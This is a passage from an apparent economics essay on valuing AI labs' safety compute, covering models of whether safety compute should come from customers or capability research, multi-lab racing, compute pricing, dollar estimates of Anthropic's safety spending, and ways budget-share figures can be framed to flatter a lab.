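The figure follows from the table. A point from research cuts 25 percent more hazard, so it is worth paying up to 25 percent more than 0.39 for it, or 0.49 index units. Its actual cost has two parts. Better models reach customers later, which costs 0.297 units in every case. The takeoff also ends 3.4 days later, and during those days customers get service from a lab that is still busy with research. That service is worth 0.568 units, and the loss is the proportion by which finishing would have increased it. If c is the customers' share after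 the takeoff,

cost of a point from research = 0.297 + 0.568 × (√(c ÷ 0.352) − 1)

A cost of 0.49 corresponds to a c of about 0.635. Setting c to 0.95 and 0.45 gives the costs of 0.66 and 0.37 in the table.

#### When to spend the compute

In Gan's model, when the lab spends compute on safety matters more than whether it takes that compute from customers or research. If the compute comes only from customer service, spending the same service budget mostly at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51.0 percent, compared with 57.7 percent under a constant share. The best schedule Gan found puts more than a third of compute into safety at first and returns to 5 percent by the midpoint of his capability scale. Customers lose less service from a given share early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models, and the knowledge gained reduces risk at every later stage. Letting the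 lab take compute from research as well improves the constant-share result by at most 2.9 percentage points.

### Assumptions that reverse the answer

Three of Gan's assumptions can each reverse the ranking of the two sources.

| Assumption | Main case | Customers cheaper even if they can't use freed chips | Research cheaper whatever customers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research's initial share of compute | 50% | Below 42% | Above 64% |
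| Response of research pace to compute | 0.5 | Above 0.85 | Below 0.31 |
| Exponent in the value of services | 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.25 |

Taking one percentage point of a lab's compute away from research causes less delay if the lab already puts most of its compute there, because the point is a smaller share of the research total. The response in the second row is the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by 1 percent. If the response is low, researchers can lose chips without slowing down much.

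The exponent describes how fast the value of service flattens out as customers get more of it. At 0.5, value grows with the square root of service, and the lower the exponent, the less the last few chips are worth compared with the first. Gan links the exponent to the price elasticity of demand, which is 1 ÷ (1 − exponent) if customers pay what the last unit is worth to them. The main case's exponent of 0.5 therefore implies an elasticity of 2. The short-run estimates in the section on company accounts are just above 1, which implies an exponent near zero and would make research a much cheaper source of extra safety compute, though those estimates may be too low for a period as long as a takeoff.

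The ranking can also change with the programme's size. When the service budget passes about 30 percent, customers have so little compute left that each additional chip is very valuable to them. Research then becomes the cheaper source, even if all the freed chips can serve customers later.

The assumed probability of catastrophe does not affect the ranking. Lowering it from 75 to 25 percent scales every hazard down by the same factor, so the break-even share stays at 63.5 percent. Doubling the length of the takeoff lowers the share only to 60.9 percent. The productivity of safety research matters more. If it were about a seventh of what Gan assumes, customers would be the cheaper source of compute in either case.

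### The customers' loss and the lab's loss

Gan counts what customers lose, which can be quite different from what the lab loses. Suppose, as in the section on company accounts, that the 720,000-hour safety project uses $2.16 million of compute and displaces service worth $14.6 million to customers. At an elasticity of 2, the lab loses only $7.3 million of revenue, because it can charge the remaining customers more. The $7.3 million is the private opportunity cost, and the $14.6 million is closer to the social one.

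If the chips come from research instead, customers would eventually lose about $25 million by Gan's ratios (0.66 ÷ 0.39 × $14.6 million), or $14 million with 0.37 in place of 0.66. These conversions are rough because his ratios describe a share of compute held throughout a takeoff, not compute used in a single month of 2026.

### How Anthropic seems to value research compute

Gan also tries to infer what an hour of research is worth to Anthropic. He cites the company's long-standing shortage of compute and its description of itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Anthropic could have sold more to customers by moving chips out of research but chose not to, he reasons, so an hour of research must be worth more to the company than the revenue that hour would have earned. He notes that part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals.

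A shortage alone is weak evidence for this. If customer demand rises suddenly, a lab that values the two uses equally will also run short until it can move chips between them. Some of the unmet requests could also come from Anthropic's own researchers.

Anthropic's spending is better evidence. If a dollar of compute for paying customers earned $6.74 in both the second and third quarters of 2026, those customers account for only about $0.8 billion of the $4.3 billion rise in compute spending from one quarter to the next. Allowing for lower customer prices and compute that cost 20 percent more on average raises this to about $1.4 billion. Most of the increase therefore probably went to research, staff use and free users, while Anthropic was paying a premium for chips at short notice. Its managers seem to have thought some of this work was worth at least the premium price.

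That is a lower bar than Gan's. To beat sales to customers, a dollar of research compute had to be worth more than the revenue it displaced, which on the earlier estimates could be from about $1 to $6.74. His ranking is plausible, but it doesn't give a dollar value for an hour of research.

He also concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is more than the 64 percent in the table. He acknowledges that the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If the true figure is 73 percent and those uses took more than 9 points of it, capability research was below 64 percent, and the research share alone no longer supports his conclusion.

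### Whether slower capability research is a loss

So far, delay has counted as a cost, as it would for a lab's managers. For people who want AI progress to slow down, the delay is a benefit.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits, which he hopes will include cures for most major diseases, or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. But he also says that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

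Gan's numbers give a rough estimate of how much the safety benefit of delay offsets the cost of taking compute from research. A point of compute from research cuts 25 percent more hazard than one from customers, entirely because of the delay. Getting the same extra cut from customers' compute would cost about 0.10 index units (25 percent of 0.39). Subtracting this lowers the net cost of a point from research from 0.66 to 0.56 units, or from 0.37 to 0.27 in the lower-cost case. Delay is still mostly a loss on these figures. The net loss would disappear in the lower-cost case for someone who valued safety about four times as highly as the regulator's budget implies, and in both cases at about seven times.

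The benefit depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time. When Gan cuts the productivity of safety research to a tenth of its value in his main case, the delay itself adds hazard, because people spend longer with dangerous models and learn little. The delay switches from reducing hazard to adding it when productivity falls to about 16 percent of the main-case value.

It is also unclear when a slowdown helps most. The AI Futures Project objects that holding research to a fixed share of compute adds time mainly at low levels of capability. It would prefer the extra time late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's best schedules cut research early, because early knowledge protects against all later hazard. His main case assumes that lessons from weak models apply equally well to strong ones and that researchers'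 productivity never rises. If either assumption is badly wrong, the case for slowing down later is stronger.

A modelling choice can also make delay look better than it is. Gan tried a version in which customers return to 45 percent of compute after the takeoff, even though they could use more. A slowed lab could give them 93 percent in the final months, more than a finished lab would, so delay seemed to pay for itself. He rejects the result because a finished lab would have no reason to hold back chips that customers could use.

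#### One lab's delay and everyone's

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce cumulative hazard for a lab to accept the delay. A lab competing with two others would need a cut of 0.083, enough to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent. If all three labs followed a common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

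The single lab's figure has three parts:

- 0.0025 for the ordinary cost of waiting for a reward
- 0.005 because each lab bears only a third of the danger it adds
- 0.075 for its better chance of winning the market from its rivals

The last part, about nine-tenths of the total, is no gain to the industry because each lab wins it at another's expense. Much of the private opportunity cost of research compute could therefore disappear if every lab slowed down together. The proportion is uncertain because Gan set the strength of competition so that labs would choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on research. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the single lab's figure is 0.017, about seven times the common-rule figure instead of 33 times.

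This could explain how a lab's leader can call for a general slowdown while the lab keeps racing. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and he argues against trusting Amodei with the decision. A leading lab would keep its lead if everyone slowed equally, so Anthropic may have less to lose from the proposal than a lab trying to catch up.

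The common rule is best for the labs' combined interests, but not necessarily for society, because it leaves out two groups. Counting the people who would suffer in a catastrophe would justify a longer delay, while counting patients who might die waiting for a cure would justify a shorter one.

#### What rivals do

The single-lab model represents rivals only by capping any delay at 12 months. In the three-lab model, rivals can respond. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas it falls to 6 percent if all three labs make the same cut. Delay at one lab therefore probably improves safety less than the single-lab model implies.

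Requiring more safety compute can speed up research. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share of compute rises from 5 to 10 percent, the labs raise research from 50 to 59 percent because the safety work makes going faster less dangerous. Customers' share falls from 45 to 31 percent, so each extra point of safety compute displaces nearly three points of customer service. Risk still falls, from 75 to 67.5 percent. The model probably exaggerates the effect on customers, since its labs earn nothing from them during the race and have no reason to protect their share.

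In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI or set a minimum for safety compute, so it leaves this incentive in place.

### When labs can buy more compute

In both of Gan's models, the lab's total compute grows on a fixed schedule. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let labs buy as much as they want at a given price and divide it between safety and performance. Their model therefore suits a lab planning years ahead better than one that is waiting for chips. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning the market, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts every lab. The two depend on compute as follows:

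performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical labs, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lab doubles its compute for both safety and performance. Performance rises by 41 percent. If θ is 0.5, safety rises by 19 percent, but if θ is 1.5, it falls by 16 percent, because the extra safety compute doesn't fully offset the danger added by the more powerful system. A higher price makes labs buy less compute for both purposes, so it lowers safety in the first case and raises it in the second.

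The price also changes how labs divide their compute. The table shows the solution to the equations for two identical labs, using invented values for the constants (A is 10, B is 1, and a disaster costs each lab as much as winning the market is worth).

| θ | Price of compute | Safety's share of compute | Probability of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 40% | 89.1% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 37% | 89.9% |
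| 0.5 | 1 | 61% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 65% | 70.7% |

In both cases, safety and its share of compute move in opposite directions. As a lab becomes safer, the next hour of safety compute prevents less harm, so the lab gives safety a smaller share. An official who watched only the compute share after a rise in chip prices would draw the wrong conclusion about whether the lab had become safer.

Nobody has a good estimate of θ. Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. They tested their claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, but did not prove that the claims always hold.

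In the same model, subsidizing a single lab with a large enough discount can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A modest discount can make disaster more likely, since the labs that fall behind may cut safety to catch up. This often happens even when the subsidized lab is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals.

In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that changing the price of compute for some or all labs is a promising way to improve safety. He thinks it would probably be much better to attach conditions to a compute discount, for example by giving it only to labs that pass a safety audit. A government could also subsidise only safety compute, which would make safety cheaper without making performance cheaper, if auditors could tell safety work from performance work.

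## Safety budgets recalculated under each price

Outsiders can put a rough dollar value on Anthropic's safety compute from what the company has published. Its accounts show its compute bill, and its usage log shows the percentage of compute that went to safety.

### Anthropic's 6 percent in dollars

The company spent about $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July. To connect the two figures, an estimate also needs research's share of the bill, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than serving paying customers. Treating all of that as research gives

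$5.56bn × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $244 million

This is the contract cost, since the $5.56 billion is what Anthropic paid. The opportunity cost could be far higher. If paying customers had the remaining 27 percent, the quarter's $11.56 billion of revenue came to $7.70 per dollar of their compute. At that rate, the chips used for safety could have earned close to $1.9 billion. A shorter formula gives the same answer:

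0.06 × $11.56bn × (0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ $1.88 billion

The opportunity-cost estimate does not depend on the compute bill. If Anthropic had paid half as much for its chips, the contract cost of its safety work would have halved, but the revenue it gave up would have been the same.

At Anthropic's own ratio of $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on all compute, the lost revenue would be only $0.51 billion, because the ratio includes spending on research chips, which earned no revenue.

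#### What the estimate assumes

The 73 percent also covers free users and employees' everyday use of Claude. The 6 percent is a share of research and development compute, which probably excludes most of that use. The research share is therefore below 73 percent, perhaps closer to the 60 percent estimated for 2025.

The figures also cover different periods. The usage log covers the week of 13 to 20 July, in the third quarter, when the compute bill was $9.86 billion. The 73 percent is an average for the first half, and customers' share may have risen to about 31 percent by the second quarter. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

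| Assumption | Contract cost | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|
| Research took 73% of second-quarter compute | $244m | $1.88bn |
| Research took 60%, free users and staff the rest | $200m | $1.54bn |
| Research took 50%, free users and staff the rest | $167m | $1.28bn |
| Customers took 31% and research 69% | $230m | $1.54bn |
| Third-quarter bill and revenue, research 73% | $432m | $2.75bn |

Rounding matters less. If "about 6 percent" meant anything from 5.5 to 6.5 percent, the contract cost in the top row would be between $223 million and $264 million.

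Every row also assumes that an hour of safety compute cost as much as Anthropic's average hour. Epoch AI thinks the company's Google and Amazon chips are cheaper than its Nvidia chips, so the contract cost was lower if safety teams mostly used Google and Amazon chips.

Other omissions would raise the estimate. Anthropic describes the 6 percent as conservative, according to 凤凰网, because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. If the mixed work took another 5 percent of research compute, and the classifiers used 4 percent of all compute, as they do at the lab in Dean and Larsen's first example, the contract cost would be about $669 million, almost three times the figure in the top row. Both percentages are guesses, but neither is unreasonably high.

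Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent. EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of research compute, but 凤凰网 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. If 凤凰网 is right, applying the 12 percent to the whole research bill would wrongly double the estimate to $487 million. A lab could also do this deliberately to inflate its estimate.

#### The same hours at other prices

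To price the work any other way, we need to know how many GPU-hours it used. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, $244 million buys 125 million hours. The price may have changed by 2026, but a rough check suggests it is still about right. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Running all of them through the second quarter would use 2.6 billion hours, so a bill of $5.56 billion works out to $2.14 an hour. The fleet had presumably grown by then, which would lower the price. Epoch AI's range for the fleet is wide, and its ends imply prices of $1.48 and $3.02.

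| Price | Value of 125 million hours |
|---|---|
| $1 an hour, roughly the most Google's own chips cost it | $125m |
| $1.95 an hour, contract cost | $244m |
| $2.35 an hour, one-year H100 contract in March 2026 | $294m |
| Revenue given up, elasticity of 2 | $0.94bn |
| Revenue given up, customers waiting at a fixed price | $1.88bn |

The chips used for safety, 4.4 percent of the total, would have added 16 percent to the compute serving customers. Anthropic could have earned the bottom figure of $1.88 billion only if it was turning away that much business at its existing prices. If it had to cut prices to sell the extra compute, a demand elasticity of 2 would halve the figure, and one of 1.1 would reduce it to about $170 million.

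An investor could draw quite different conclusions from the table, depending on the price used. Safety compute cost a quarter of Anthropic's $974 million second-quarter operating profit at contract cost, and nearly twice that profit in lost revenue. Closing the safety teams would have almost tripled the profit only if all their chips had gone to serving paying customers and enough customers had been waiting for them. Managers would probably have given some of the chips to capability research, which would have earned nothing that quarter.

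### Three labs

Comparing labs is harder, because they pay different prices. Consider three hypothetical labs over one quarter, with all their hours already converted to H100-equivalents.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety GPU-hours | 80m | 50m | 30m |
| What the lab pays per hour | $1 | $2 | $4 |
| Shadow price per hour | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| Safety compute at what the lab pays | $80m | $100m | $120m |
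| Safety compute at a $3 rental price | $240m | $150m | $90m |
| Safety compute at the shadow price | $320m | $400m | $240m |

Each lab ranks first at one of the prices. Lab A resembles Google, which owns its chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing costs Google DeepMind under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, because the lab mostly uses Google's own TPUs and pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that an hour on Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44 percent less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, a chip of similar rated speed.

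Labs B and C rent. B pays about what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, on long contracts. C needed chips quickly, as Anthropic did for part of its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Renting isn't always so much more expensive than owning. Epoch AI assumes that Meta pays only $1.20 to $1.50 an hour under its long cloud contracts, which is closer to A's cost than to B's.

#### Why C leads on spending

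C spends the most on safety because its chips are expensive, even though it does the least safety computing. If it replaced its short-notice rentals with contracts at $2 an hour, its safety spending would fall from $120 million to $60 million, and it would rank last while running the same experiments.

The choice of measure could matter if a government offered a tax credit for safety spending. A credit of 20 percent of the compute bill would give Lab C $24 million for 30 million GPU-hours and Lab A $16 million for 80 million, which would reward C for paying more per hour. A credit of 30 cents per GPU-hour would give A $24 million and C $9 million, but auditors would have to count hours as well as check invoices.

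#### Why A leads at the rental price

A common price ranks the labs by GPU-hours, and the ranking is the same at $2 or $6 as at $3.

The ranking depends on the conversion between chips. If A's 80 million were unconverted hours on a chip slower than an H100, A would still lead B only if each hour was worth more than 0.625 of an H100-hour. Epoch AI rates Amazon's Trainium2 at 0.66, so A would narrowly keep its lead if it used that chip.

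#### Why B leads at the shadow price

B has customers or researchers waiting for chips, and a GPU-hour is worth twice as much to it as to A. B's safety budget exceeds A's once its shadow price is more than 1.6 times A's, because A uses 1.6 times as many GPU-hours on safety. C's shadow price would have to be more than 2.67 times A's for its budget to exceed A's.

A's shadow price of $4 an hour could mean that it has few people waiting, or that it can get more chips made fairly quickly. The real Google may be shorter of chips than A, since it turned cloud customers away in 2026. If A's shadow price were above $5, it would lead B as well. The uncertainty in any outside estimate is much larger than a dollar an hour, so the ranking at shadow prices is much less secure than the other two.

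Shadow prices also reflect how well a lab planned. Suppose B ordered too few chips last year, while A ordered enough. B's safety work now displaces more valuable jobs than A's does, so it does cost B more. But safety advocates would be wrong to take the whole $400 million as a sign of B's devotion, because part of it comes from a forecasting mistake.

C's shadow price will stay at $8 until suppliers can deliver more chips at $4. The opportunity cost of its safety work would then fall to the $120 million it pays.

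The comparisons so far don't account for the labs' sizes. Suppose A used 1,600 million GPU-hours for research in the quarter, B 625 million and C 250 million. Safety's share of research compute would be 5 percent at A, 8 percent at B and 12 percent at C, whatever the price per GPU-hour.

### Targets stated as a share of the budget

Proposals for safety spending at AI labs often set a share of the budget instead of a share of compute. Gan cites one by Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The target is in money, so compute counts toward it at whatever price the lab's budget uses, normally contract cost if the lab rents its hardware and depreciation if it owns it.

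Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 research and development expenses at $19 billion, of which about $8 billion was for compute. A lab with that budget could reach the target of one third, or $6.33 billion, with very different amounts of safety compute.

| Safety's share of research compute | Safety's share of the other $11bn |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58% |
| 6% | 53% |
| 33% | 33% |
| 79% | 0% |

The extreme rows are unrealistic, but a lab that hired many safety staff and gave them few chips could honestly claim to have met the target. If compute were worth twice its contract cost, safety's share of the whole budget would be 23 percent in the top row and 47 percent in the bottom row. Only the lab in the 33 percent row would meet the target at every price because, as in the earlier example, the price of compute changes safety's share of the budget only when safety's shares of staff and compute differ.

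"Ethical use" is broad enough that a lab could count privacy reviews or work on bias, which may need hardly any chips, alongside research on controlling powerful models.

#### Pricing the two halves of the fraction differently

A lab can also raise its share a good deal by changing the price of safety compute alone. Take the same $19 billion budget, and suppose safety gets 6 percent of the research compute, or $480 million, plus $1 billion of the other spending. Safety's share is

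($0.48bn + $1bn) ÷ $19bn = 7.8%

Now the lab argues that its safety chips could have earned $7.70 for every dollar they cost, as in the highest estimate for Anthropic. It values the safety compute at $3.70 billion and leaves the rest of the budget alone:

($3.70bn + $1bn) ÷ $19bn = 24.7%

The lab has raised safety's share most of the way to a third without buying any more compute. If it valued all its research compute at $7.70 per dollar, safety's share would be 6.5 percent, lower than at contract cost. The $7.70 may be a fair estimate of what an hour was worth, but the lab applied it only to the safety compute in the numerator, which raised the share.

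An auditor could catch this by asking which price the lab used in the numerator and which in the denominator. It would be harder to catch in a press release that gave only the percentage.

#### What a third would cost Anthropic

If the target applied to compute alone, safety would get a third of Anthropic's estimated research bill for the second quarter, or $1.35 billion. That is $1.11 billion more than the $244 million above. Taking the extra compute from paying customers would remove about three quarters of what they use, so nearly all of it would have to come from capability research. The $7.70 figure can't price that shift, because it measures lost sales and the company would lose few sales, at least at first.

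The cost can also be expressed as a slowdown, using Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of its compute. If everything in the research bill except safety is capability research, capability research's share would fall from 94 to 67 percent, and it would proceed at about 84 percent of its old pace. A lab leader can probably judge the value of avoiding that slowdown more easily than the value of a GPU-hour.

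A fixed dollar target also pays for a changing amount of computing. At the one-year H100 rental price of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025, a safety budget of $1 billion paid for 588 million GPU-hours. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, it paid for 426 million, 28 percent fewer. A lab that rented at market rates and kept its safety budget fixed over those five months could have reported steady spending despite this cut in the computing available for safety research.

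#### Borrowing a percentage from nuclear power

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes that labs commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The pseudonymous writer calls 25 percent "obviously, not enough" for models that strong, but hopes it would set a precedent for larger commitments.

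The 25 percent is the midpoint of a range from nuclear power, where, according to the post, 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost often goes to safety. The proposal turns this share of money, measured at purchase cost, into a share of compute.

The conversion works only if the lab can buy more chips. If safety equipment makes up a quarter of a nuclear plant's capital cost, the plant cost a third more than it would have without the equipment, and it still has all its generating capacity. A lab would do the equivalent by buying a third more chips and using them for safety. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to move a quarter of them from other work to safety, as if the nuclear plant had shut down some of its turbines.

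The hypothetical lab from the section on price theory has 100,000 chips, with 6,000 on safety and a shadow price of $10 per chip-hour. To raise safety's share to 25 percent with a fixed fleet, it would move 19,000 chips from customers and capability research, losing work worth an average of $12.38 per chip-hour, or about $2.06 billion a year. With enough notice, it could instead reach 25 percent without taking chips from other teams, by ordering 25,300 extra chips at $3 an hour each and using them all for safety. That would cost $666 million a year.

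A proposal that sets safety compute as a share of GPU-hours avoids these difficulties with dollar shares. The AI Futures Project's minimum share does this, as did OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though that pledge was ambiguous in other ways.

### A thousandth of the cost of training

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the safety testing required by recent American bills would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a model. It estimates the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. Because a company would pay higher salaries, it assumes a lab would spend $25 million on similar work. It compares this with a likely cost of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6.

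The $25 million figure mainly covers staff, on the assumption that the lab can supply whatever chips the tests need at about what they cost a nonprofit. The $25 billion to $75 billion figure seems closer to the cost of building the data centres, which would serve for years and train other models as well. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on all its cloud compute in 2025, so a single training run soon afterwards could hardly have used $25 billion of chip time.

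Cottier and colleagues put the cost of acquiring GPT-4's hardware at 20 times the amortized cost of the training run. If the same ratio held for GPT-6, the run would cost between $1.25 billion and $3.75 billion, and the $25 million of testing would be 0.7 to 2 percent of that. This share is about twenty times higher than the share of acquisition cost, for the same amount of testing. The ratio for GPT-6 could be quite different, since it depends on how long the run lasts and how quickly the chips lose value.

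Astral Codex Ten asked people who work in AI labs about the thousandth, and they suggested about 1 percent of training costs. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. Delay is an opportunity cost, and it can be much larger than the testing budget. If a lab with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, about $1.3 billion a week, had a new model that would raise sales by 10 percent, holding the release back for one week of tests would cost it $130 million in revenue, about five times the $25 million. If the tests ran while engineers finished other work and the release date didn't move, the lab would lose no revenue.

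The article's main conclusion holds up fairly well at any of these prices. The article starts from a ten-to-one American advantage over China in compute and calculates that a 2 percent increase in training costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. Even if the tests cost five times as much, the ratio would still be about 9.1 to one.

#### Testing and monitoring

OpenAI's safety monitoring, with the 20 percent compute overhead that Constantin reported, is much more expensive than this kind of testing. That figure and the thousandth can both be right, because a lab tests a model before release or a few times a year, while monitoring runs for as long as the monitored systems do.

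The figures also use different units. The 20 percent compares compute with compute, so it would be the same at $1 or $8 an hour, as long as the monitors run on similar chips. On a training run that used $1.25 billion of chip time, a 20 percent overhead would cost $250 million, ten times the testing budget. The same overhead would cut the ten-to-one advantage to about 8.3 to one, though the bills don't require monitoring on that scale.

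Constantin also reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training. A pause adds no hours to a safety log, so none of the budgets discussed so far would include it. It costs nothing at a rental price, and nothing at contract cost apart from any chips that sit idle. Its opportunity cost is the value of having the model sooner, minus the value of whatever the chips did in the meantime. If the model was commercially important, the pause may have cost OpenAI more than a year of safety testing did.

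### Changing the price between one report and the next

A lab can mislead people with accurate figures. Lab B can truthfully tell a senator that its safety compute cost $400 million in a quarter, the value of the work it gave up, and tell its shareholders that the bill was $100 million. Labs that oppose a minimum share and labs that want credit for meeting one have the same incentive to quote the higher figure.

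B can also switch methods. Suppose that next year it cuts its safety compute from 50 million GPU-hours a quarter to 40 million, and changes from its $2 contract cost to a $3 rental price, explaining truthfully that the new method is easier to compare with other labs'. Its reported quarterly spending rises from $100 million to $120 million, so B can announce a 20 percent increase even though it did 20 percent less safety computing. If it also restated the earlier quarter at $3, it would have to report that spending fell from $150 million to $120 million.
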